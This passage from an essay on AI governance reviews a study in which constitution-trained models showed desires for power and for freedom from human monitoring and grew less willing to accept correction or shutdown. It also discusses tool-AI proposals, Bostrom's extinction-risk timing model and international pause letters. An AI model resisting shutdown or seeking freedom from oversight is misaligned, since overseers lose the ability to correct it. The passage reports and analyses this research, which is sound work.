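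They measured two kinds of safety. The first was whether the models would help users with things like weapons, cybercrime and harassment. The second was whether the models showed attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a much more powerful AI, including a desire for wealth, power or freedom from human monitoring. The virtuous models did especially well on the first but got worse on the second with more training. The subordinate models showed the least of these tendencies but were the most likely to help users do harm.

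The virtuous constitution encouraged the models to value their own independence, so it isn't surprising that they became less willing to accept human control. The tests also don't measure how likely such a model would be to disempower anyone if it could. A model that asks for reasons before it accepts a shutdown may still accept it. Many of the tests used a fairly small model, though Del Pinal and colleagues repeated the main results on larger ones.

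Del Pinal and colleagues say that systematic subordination "inevitably" makes misuse more likely. Their experiments don't establish that this is inevitable, because an AI could refuse harmful orders without resisting correction. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and still hand over his rifle when his commander dismisses him. An AI like this wouldn't help a dictator, although he might be able to retrain it until it did.

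### Building tools instead

Even if other outcomes are possible, AGI may be too dangerous to build. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people should build powerful tools instead. He defines AGI as a system that combines great intelligence, great generality, and the ability to act with little human direction. He thinks each property can be useful, but that a system with all three at or above the highest human level could replace people, who couldn't control it.

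One tool might design drugs better than any chemist but be unable to do anything else. Another might know about every subject but need approval before carrying out any plan. Aguirre expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education while leaving people in charge. To prevent AGI, he proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Only a few companies make the specialised chips needed, which should make the limits easier to enforce. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine the three properties. He doesn't rule out more powerful AI forever, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build it, once people know how to do so safely.

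This would directly reduce the risk of a takeover. It would do less to prevent total algorithmic planning, because institutions could bring that about without an AGI by refusing to overrule their narrow tools. Aguirre accepts that tools could be very disruptive but thinks governments can manage the risks. It may be hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. A company that has to approve a tool's every action has an incentive to automate the approvals, and several narrow tools working together may do much of what one general system could.

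### What people would give up

The strongest argument against giving up AGI is that it might save people who would otherwise die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to having risky heart surgery when refusing the operation is also dangerous.

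In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the huge medical benefit. If superintelligence extended remaining life to only 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. And if Aguirre's tools could deliver the same medical advances, launching would add no years at all, and the acceptable risk would be zero. A crucial question is therefore how much of the benefit requires AGI.

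Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. The table gives the delay that maximises average life expectancy under his formula for different initial levels of risk.

| Initial risk that everyone dies | Best delay if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best delay if the risk halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0.6 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
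| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Under the model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch once the risk is down to about 19%, because waiting longer would lose more years of life than it saved. Many people would find a 19% chance of extinction unacceptable. The formula gives this result because it counts only the lifespans of people now alive and values a very long life proportionately more than an ordinary one. Bostrom relaxes the second assumption in later versions, which leads to more cautious results, but the best delays are still mostly short.

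He also expects safety research to progress fastest once people can study a working AGI. He therefore favours building one quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The pause would depend on people being able to control the system while they studied it.

The loss of human decision-making makes little difference in Bostrom's basic calculation. Suppose that launching AGI led either to extinction or to 1,400 years under total algorithmic planning, and that people considered such a life half as good as life today. The highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall only from 97% to 94%. To reject a launch on these terms, one would have to value choosing for oneself much more highly, or care about something other than how long and how well people now alive will live.

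Many people do care about other things, especially future generations, who would never exist if everyone died. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set this perspective aside, and that the best timing overall depends on other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nonetheless calls the paper accelerationist, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. A critic discussing Bostrom's paper expects people to quote it as a general argument for speed, despite its disclaimers. The reply there is that studying one part of a complicated moral question separately can be useful. That is fair, but it means the 97% figure doesn't establish what risk a government should accept.

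### If others build it anyway

Another objection to stopping is that less careful rivals would go ahead. Who builds AGI first makes little difference if any AGI built soon would kill everyone, but if the main danger is misuse, it could matter enormously whether a democracy or a dictatorship has the most powerful system.

The objection is much weaker against an agreement that binds all the leading competitors. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China might eventually agree not to build superintelligence. Today they have to extrapolate to see the danger, but increasingly capable systems could make it visible if progress is gradual. If AI improved too suddenly, there would be no time to negotiate after the warnings.

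Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong even if countries agreed to one. Countries might cheat, or move the work into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might improve during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. A temporary pause might become permanent, and enforcing it might push the world towards totalitarianism. Opponents of total algorithmic planning have a particular reason to worry about totalitarianism, though inspecting a few large data centres is far less intrusive than planning everybody's life.

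### The option to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

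The letter asks for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), not for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). People who disagree about AGI could therefore support it for different reasons. Aguirre's limits on computing power require ways to verify who is using how much. Bostrom considers a pause worthwhile after people have built AGI, and an internationally agreed version of that pause would also require such verification.

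But the letter doesn't specify how dangerous AI would have to become before anybody slowed down, or who would decide. Companies could support the research and keep racing while they waited for it. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the companies to coordinate among themselves to prevent a catastrophe, without waiting for an international system. Such an agreement could start sooner, but it would restrain only the companies that joined, and they might abandon it when a competitor began to catch up.
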